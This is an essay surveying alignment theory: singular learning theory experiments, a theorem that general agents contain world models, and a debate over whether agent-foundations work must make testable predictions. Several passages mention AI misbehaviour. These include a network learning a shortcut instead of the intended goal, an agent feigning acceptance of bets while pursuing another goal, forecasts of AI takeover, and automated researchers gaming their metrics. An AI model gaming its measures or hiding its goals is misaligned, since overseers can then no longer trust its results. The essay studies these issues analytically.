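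Carroll and colleagues gave transformers examples of a linear relationship and asked for the next value. A network could solve this by working out the relationship from the examples or by memorising the relationships that appeared in training. The networks first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated LLC, and then moved to the memorising one, which had the higher LLC. This is the order that the free energy formula implies. The memorising solution was more complex but generalised less well, so complexity should not be equated with quality.

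The clearest case of a prediction stated before its test comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), four of them at Timaeus, replaced loss with regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. They proved a version of Watanabe's formula for this setting and used it to predict that regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the LLC would rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the rise in the LLC was the more informative prediction.

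The test used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a 13 × 13 grid with walls around the edge. A network with 15 convolutional layers chose the mouse's moves, and the reward was larger the sooner the mouse reached the cheese. There were only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others.

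The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, which is efficient only when the cheese is in the corner. Next it moved in a fixed direction towards the corner, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Between these phases, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as predicted. The LLC was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 runs in the first phase. During the last phase it fell gradually in every run, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The two predictions did not cover this decline, but it fits the formula, which makes the solution with the lower λ more probable when two solutions have equal regret.

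These are successes for the theory, but they are qualitative. Elliott and colleagues do not calculate the training step at which a transition should occur, because nobody knows how to convert the formula's n into steps of gradient descent. Other theories also predict that networks learn simple patterns first. Saxe and colleagues, for example, showed that deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations in the data earliest. A sudden drop in regret also does not show that a posterior has switched. A commenter on *Announcing Timaeus* similarly asked researchers to clarify whether "phase transition" meant an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise.

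### What its tools have measured

Much recent research uses SLT to examine networks, not to predict how they will develop. One tool is the susceptibility, which in physics describes how a material responds to an outside influence. In a neural network, it measures how a component would respond if the training data changed slightly, for instance to include more code. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find clusters in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is evidence that they were not peculiar to the small model.

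Timaeus has also worked on data attribution, tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The usual tool, the influence function, estimates the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. The classical version requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse when the network is singular. A seminar by Hoogland, listed in Timaeus' *Latest News*, generalises the influence function using SLT.

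Researchers also want to run the analysis in reverse, choosing data that will produce a desired internal structure. *Patterning* (2026) pursues this with susceptibilities and treats the LLC as one of the quantities to target. This would be more useful for alignment than a better description of a finished model, because developers could act on it during training.

All this research relies on the hypothesis that a network's internal structure affects the loss near its parameters in detectable ways. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) studies this hypothesis in Turing machines, idealised computers whose workings researchers can read directly from their rules. Neural networks have no such rules, so to test the hypothesis in them, researchers must first find a mechanism by some other method.

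Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this in Pythia-1B. By intervening on the model's components, for example by removing a component's output, they identified a five-stage mechanism that the model uses to close nested brackets. They then measured the geometry of the loss for all 144 components at 154 points in training. If the hypothesis is right, a component's parameters should become more tightly constrained as the task comes to depend on that component.

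Changes in a component's curvature partly tracked changes in its effect on the task, with a median correlation of 0.51 between neighbouring checkpoints. However, much of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared, and curvature is a standard measure that researchers can use without SLT. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, generally tracked changes in effect across the components, but it did not track the growth of a component that was already part of the mechanism. Pythia-1B gets only about 60 per cent of the closing brackets right, so a model that has mastered its task might give a clearer result.

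### The argument for alignment

*You Are What You Eat*, which Gietelink Oldenziel co-wrote with seven others, argues that alignment needs this kind of theory. Most alignment methods change the data a model learns from. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour or train it on human preferences. The data influence the model's internal structure, which determines what the model does in situations unlike its training. Developers control the data and observe the behaviour, but understand little of what happens in between.

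Ordinary testing may therefore fail to reveal a wrong goal. If the cheese had always been in the corner, a mouse that had learned to go to the corner would have earned the same reward as one that had learned to go to the cheese.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues then use the free energy formula to argue that even perfect data might not be enough. If developers wrote thousands of pages of specifications and only fully aligned behaviour achieved the lowest loss, that behaviour might still involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, which would give it a high λ. A shortcut that handles most cases would have a slightly higher loss and a lower λ. With the numbers in the table above, the shortcut would be more probable until about 54,500 samples.

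In that case more data would eventually help. More of the same data would not help when a shortcut fits the training data exactly as well as the intended behaviour, which is arguably the more worrying case. But the formula does not imply that misaligned solutions are simpler than aligned ones. Whether they are has to be measured, and in Carroll's experiment the simpler solution was the better one. The argument is a good reason to study how data affect structure, but only weak evidence that the outcome will be bad.

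Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer two objections to their programme. One is that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for making AI more capable. They reply with the history of steam power. Engineers built early engines by tinkering, but higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents, and making the engines safe came to require thermodynamics. Anyone who fears an AI accident too large to recover from needs the understanding to come before the accidents, and the history of steam does not show that this is possible, because there the accidents came first.

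They answer the objection that neural networks are too complicated to understand by saying that interpretability researchers have already found a good deal of meaningful structure in large models. They concede that researchers may never understand these models as well as safety requires.

### Criticisms of the theory

In 2023 Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. The theory identifies the solutions that are simple for a given model, but these solutions need not be correct. Someone could design a model in which bizarre functions had the lowest λ, and Bayesian learning would favour them. In his view, an explanation of generalisation must show why the functions that are simple for neural networks so often match the real world.

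This seems right as a criticism of SLT taken alone. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the world contains algorithmic structure and that networks do well by learning it. This is plausible, but it does not follow from Watanabe's mathematics. The gap matters less if the aim is to find out which of several candidate solutions a network has learned, since λ can help distinguish them whether or not it explains why any of them works.

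In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula is true in the limit of infinite data, but objects that real datasets are finite and that, in a model with very many parameters, the terms the formula omits can be enormous. In the worked example, if the omitted terms favoured the simple solution by 100, the switch would come at about 160,000 samples instead of 54,500. Elliott and colleagues also note that a different prior (the probabilities assigned before any data) can delay a transition or eliminate it.

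Vaintrob adds that the formula requires singularities to be exact. If the error is w₁² + 10⁻¹²w₂², for example, λ is strictly 1, because both parameters affect the error. But w₂ has so little effect that detecting it would take around a trillion samples, and until then the model behaves as though λ were 1/2. Real networks probably contain many directions like this.

The best reply is that the sampling method doesn't take the limit. It measures how the loss behaves at the scale of the samples, so it would treat w₂ as free, which is the useful answer. But the estimate then depends on the scale the researcher chooses, and the theorems about λ no longer guarantee what it means. How far the samples stray in Pythia-1B therefore matters a great deal.

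The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent remains the largest problem. A posterior assigns probability to every region of parameter space, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point and may never come near the most probable region. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a way to narrow the gap by treating the neighbourhood of each point on that path as a small Bayesian model. This makes the LLC meaningful at any stage of training, but it does not determine where the path will go next. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between the two processes an open challenge. For now, the case for using the formula to predict training rests on experiments like theirs.

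### Simplex and Timaeus

By October 2026, when Gietelink Oldenziel wrote *Simplex vs Timaeus: Round One*, people were often asking how the two programmes differed. Both take a "fundamental science" approach and assume that structure in data produces structure in networks. *You Are What You Eat* cites Crutchfield's computational mechanics in support of this assumption.

Simplex looks for the structure in activations, which change with every input, while Timaeus looks for it in the loss around the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Simplex also starts with a stronger prediction, because researchers who know the process behind the data can draw the expected figure before training. Timaeus's methods need only a loss and a network, so they apply directly to models trained on ordinary text. However, a change in the LLC does not reveal which computation has changed.

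Researchers could test both theories on the same network by training it on a small artificial process like Simplex's. They could work out which distinctions a cruder predictor would ignore, estimate λ for the cruder and fuller solutions, and check whether networks learn the missing distinctions in the order the free energies imply.

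## Theories of agency: must they make predictions about trained networks?

Researchers can measure the activations and loss of any trained network, as Simplex and Timaeus do. Theorists who study goals have nothing comparable to measure, because researchers do not agree on what a goal is or which systems have one. Most theory of agency therefore concerns idealised agents, and little of it has led to experiments.

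One exception came from Google DeepMind. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a broad class of tasks, an agent cannot become good at a wide range of them without learning how its world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent could do this by reacting to the world directly instead of consulting a model of it. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's four authors, led the causal incentives track at the first ILIAD conference.

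### The world-model theorem

The theorem concerns a world with finitely many states. In each state the agent chooses between at least two actions, and the world then moves to a new state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities.

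The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives, such as carrying out a ten-step repair or else finding an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that, on every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They also assume that it never chooses at random, but they assume nothing about its design or training.

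If p is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can question such an agent can then find an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.068 of p at depth 101 and within 0.007 at depth 10,001. At the greater depth, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one yields an estimate within about 0.02 of p. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.001, the possible error at depth 101 is nearly five times p, so a competent agent may contain almost no information about such events.

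The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a stiff door opens when the agent pushes it. The agent must push the door 100 times, but first it steps left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. The agent can always get back to the door, so its success depends only on the door. The researcher only needs to watch the first step to see which bet the agent has taken. If the door opens with probability 0.3, the best possible agent steps right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. Dividing this switching point by 100 gives 0.3. An agent with half the best success rate might choose wrongly when k is between 28 and 31, where the two bets are nearly equal, but the estimate would still be between 0.28 and 0.32.

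Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent only pursues results it can get in one step, no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from its choices, even optimal ones.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random movement, and longer records made them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem provided no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals with an average shortfall of at most 4 per cent, the error fell in proportion to 1/√n, the rate in the theorem. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants theory to apply to real systems, because the predicted relationship held even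 though the agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

### What the theorem implies about language models

Language models violate most of the theorem's assumptions. They see only part of their world, choose their words partly at random and fail at many long tasks, and the world they act in changes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see everything. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, an agent foundations group that Alex Altair leads.

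The version for random choices requires δ to be below one half. In the door example, an agent could toss a coin to pick its first step and then do its best with whichever bet it had taken. It would succeed half the time however the door behaved, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its first step would reveal nothing. Agents that do better must favour the likelier bet, so they cannot use randomness to avoid learning about their world.

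Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the world. It does not show where that information is in the network or whether the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Simplex's prediction was more specific because it described a shape that researchers could look for in the activations.

The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues addressed the remaining case, recovering the world model from behaviour and a goal. But in alignment, people are usually unsure about the goal. If an agent only appeared to accept the researcher's bets while pursuing another goal, its first steps would reflect that goal, and the recovered probabilities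 could be wrong.

Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could use an agent's world model to check its plans in settings the supervisors don't understand. That is a long way off, because even their small world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, each of which needs its own set of questions, and they leave scalable methods to future work.

No experiment could refute the theorem, because a network that gave inconsistent answers would not be the kind of agent it describes. But the theorem does suggest a testable hypothesis. Researchers could put language models in a small simulated world, offer them bets like those above, and see whether the models that achieve longer goals also reveal more accurate probabilities. If they didn't, the theorem would still be true, but it would be a poor guide to language models.

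### The case for requiring predictions

In 2023 the post *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argued against theories that apply to all kinds of agents. The sharp left turn is a scenario from Nate Soares in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow far beyond their previous level and whatever had kept it aligned stops working. People who fear this scenario distrust methods found by trial and error on weaker systems, and some turn to agent foundations instead.

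The post argues that the more researchers assume about future AI, the more they can prove or observe, but the more likely it is that one of their assumptions is false. It considers it too strong to assume that future systems will be like the language models of 2023 and too weak to assume only that they will be agents, so it recommends assuming that they will be neural networks. This is arguably safer than assuming that they will maximise a utility function.

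One of its examples shows how research on existing networks could bear on the sharp left turn. Researchers in Max Tegmark's group found evidence that networks acquire their abilities in discrete pieces and learn the most useful pieces first. If general intelligence had a small, simple core, a network should learn it early, and a sudden jump late in training would be unlikely. This inference has a gap, though experiments could investigate it. "Useful" here means useful for reducing the training loss, and an ability could do little for that but still matter a great deal once an AI acts in the world.

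A commenter guessed that agent foundations researchers would answer that human values have to survive both the arrival of transformers smarter than people and whatever those transformers build next. That might be a hand-written search program or a system that learns by the same rule as the brain, so results about gradient descent might not apply to it.

Results about today's networks may not apply to future AI, even if it is still built from neural networks. Gietelink Oldenziel expects future AIs to update their own weights during use, as brains do. Timaeus's estimates describe a network at one setting of its weights, so researchers would have to keep repeating them as the weights changed, and a safety check might be out of date by the next day.

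This is a drawback of studying networks, but a general theory should still be tested on them. The more general a theory is, the more systems researchers can test it on. If a transformer is an agent, for example, a theory that covers every agent it might build should also cover the transformer itself.

### The dispute over Altair's post

Altair denies that today's models are suitable test cases. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defends working by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, an approach in which the next step has never been an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. Altair thinks that existing models do not display the phenomenon that needs explaining, and that people already have enough information about agents but do not yet understand it.

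Altair compares this with computer science, where a good definition of computation let researchers prove important results without checking them against machines. Altair added that Alan Turing developed the theory in order to build better computers, but two commenters pointed out that his 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and that practical machines came later. This correction arguably helps Altair, because it makes computability an even clearer example of useful theory that preceded its application. But several definitions of computation proposed independently in the 1930s turned out to be equivalent, and nothing similar has happened with agency. An anonymous critic in the comments suspected that computation was unusual in having such a neat definition.

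The same critic pointed out that researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, humans and language models. If a theory implies nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first powerful AI, which Soares expects to be a tangle of parts with no clearly separate goal. The critic added that researchers do not know how far such systems behave like agents at all.

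Iliad's course materials stated that any agent that reliably avoids certain self-defeating choices must behave as if it had a utility function, and a commenter disputed this. Mathematicians can determine whether the claim follows from its assumptions, but finding out whether trained models have preferences of this kind requires observing them.

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations with string theory. Showell argued that both fields had chosen subjects beyond the reach of experiment, with string theory studying extreme energies and agent foundations studying idealised superintelligence. Altair replied that this was a misunderstanding and that the aim was a theory which "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". No such theory existed yet after a little over three years of work, and it might take a few more years.

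This reply concedes the critics' main point by accepting that the theory must eventually be tested. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing models do not display the phenomenon. If they don't, a theory of agency could predict only that they will fail to act like agents, which would be a weak test. Altair could strengthen this position by specifying which properties of agency present systems have to some degree, and what the theory should predict about those properties.

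Cole Wyeth, who also works on theory of this kind, reported having predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction reasonably well from examples in their prompt, without further training. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. An experiment apparently confirmed the prediction. Wyeth called the evidence very loose, and it is, because anyone who thought language models were good at continuing patterns might have expected the same result. Still, it shows that a theory about ideal reasoners can yield a prediction about a transformer before anyone has tested it.

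### The case for letting theory come first

In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined people who want to send a rocket to the moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics. Theorists are working out how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Their critics object that real rockets are not cannonballs and that the theorists are ignoring the weather. The theorists answer that nobody knows where to aim even on a perfectly round Earth with no air, so nobody can know where to aim on the real one.

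This is a good defence of simple, unrealistic problems, which physicists use all the time, but a weaker defence of working without data. Newton imagined such a cannonball, but he could compare his theory with the moon's orbit and with laws that Johannes Kepler had derived from decades of observations of the planets. Researchers in agent foundations have simple problems like the cannonball, but they are still looking for comparable observations to test their theories against.

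John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) gives a different reason to start with concepts. A powerful system that optimises for an approximate measure of what people want tends to find the cases where the measure doesn't match what they want. Only an exact definition, a "True Name", remains reliable under that optimisation. For example, a clever enough observer may still learn about one signal from another if the two are merely uncorrelated, but not if they have no mutual information.

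Wentworth's argument implies that experiments on present systems are an incomplete test of a definition of agency, because a flawed definition may pass while optimisation is weak and fail once it is strong. But a definition that already fails on a small network is not exact, so tests on today's models can still eliminate bad definitions. This would help the field, which has many competing definitions.

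Two replies to *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* defended more open-ended research. One commenter wanted more people to puzzle about agency without a particular alignment problem in mind, and thought it was a mistake to hold all research to the same standard of clear feedback, citing Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday, who explored their subjects freely before they had theories. Another compared agent foundations with climate science. Most climate scientists want to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is studying how the climate works, and their journals do not reject papers for lacking an immediate use.

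Both replies are persuasive about usefulness, but neither shows that a theory can do without evidence. Darwin spent decades collecting specimens, Faraday spent his career in a laboratory, and climate scientists constantly compare their models with measurements. The commenter who cited Darwin and Faraday also suspected that there were still surprising empirical facts to learn about agency, which is a reason to study real systems sooner.

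In the discussion of Altair's post, the commenter aysja made the better historical case, listing concepts that came mainly from thought, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. Aysja granted that most ideas of this kind fail, but said that most experiments do too, and that the few that succeed are very valuable. The anonymous critic replied that experiments had separated the successes from the failures. Aysja's examples support giving theorists time, perhaps years, before they have to make a prediction, but the critic's point is why they must eventually make one.

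### The objection from time

Theorists may not have Altair's "few more years". Gietelink Oldenziel's post about superintelligence by Christmas appeared on 18 September 2026, and other short forecasts followed. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and that he wanted a pause. A few more years would be too slow on any of these forecasts, though others expect a much longer wait.

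Studying real networks does not remove the problem. In Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was turning from full explanations of neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Some theorists accept that their own work is not the most urgent. One, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, thinks an additional person would do more good by slowing AI down, but stays in theory because that is where their talent lies.

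Iliad has responded by trying to speed up theory, partly through faster training. It considers its fellowship long enough to produce substantial research. Such training adds researchers quickly, but it is less clear that it shortens the time needed to develop a new theory, given that Altair had not produced one after more than three years.

The other part is automation, and Iliad's plans for it include a "Textbook from the Future". The Textbook is presumably meant for teaching as well as research, since a curriculum developer would also contribute to it. The name probably alludes to Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work.

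So far, automated alignment research has worked best where a computer can score the results. Anthropic tested it on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and concluded that automation was already practical for problems of this type and that the bottleneck was now finding metrics that automated researchers could optimize without exploiting flaws in the metrics. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods reduced these failures significantly.

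Work on theories of agency produces fewer results that can be scored. AI can now prove hard theorems and a computer can check the proofs, but no proof shows that a definition of "goal" captures what people fear in a misaligned AI. If machines start producing such definitions by the thousand, people will need a quick way to discard most of them, and testing their predictions about trained networks could be one. But Anthropic's automated researchers also gamed their measures in ways the company had not anticipated. A definition that a machine had tuned to pass tests on today's networks might be the kind that Wentworth expects to fail under stronger optimisation.
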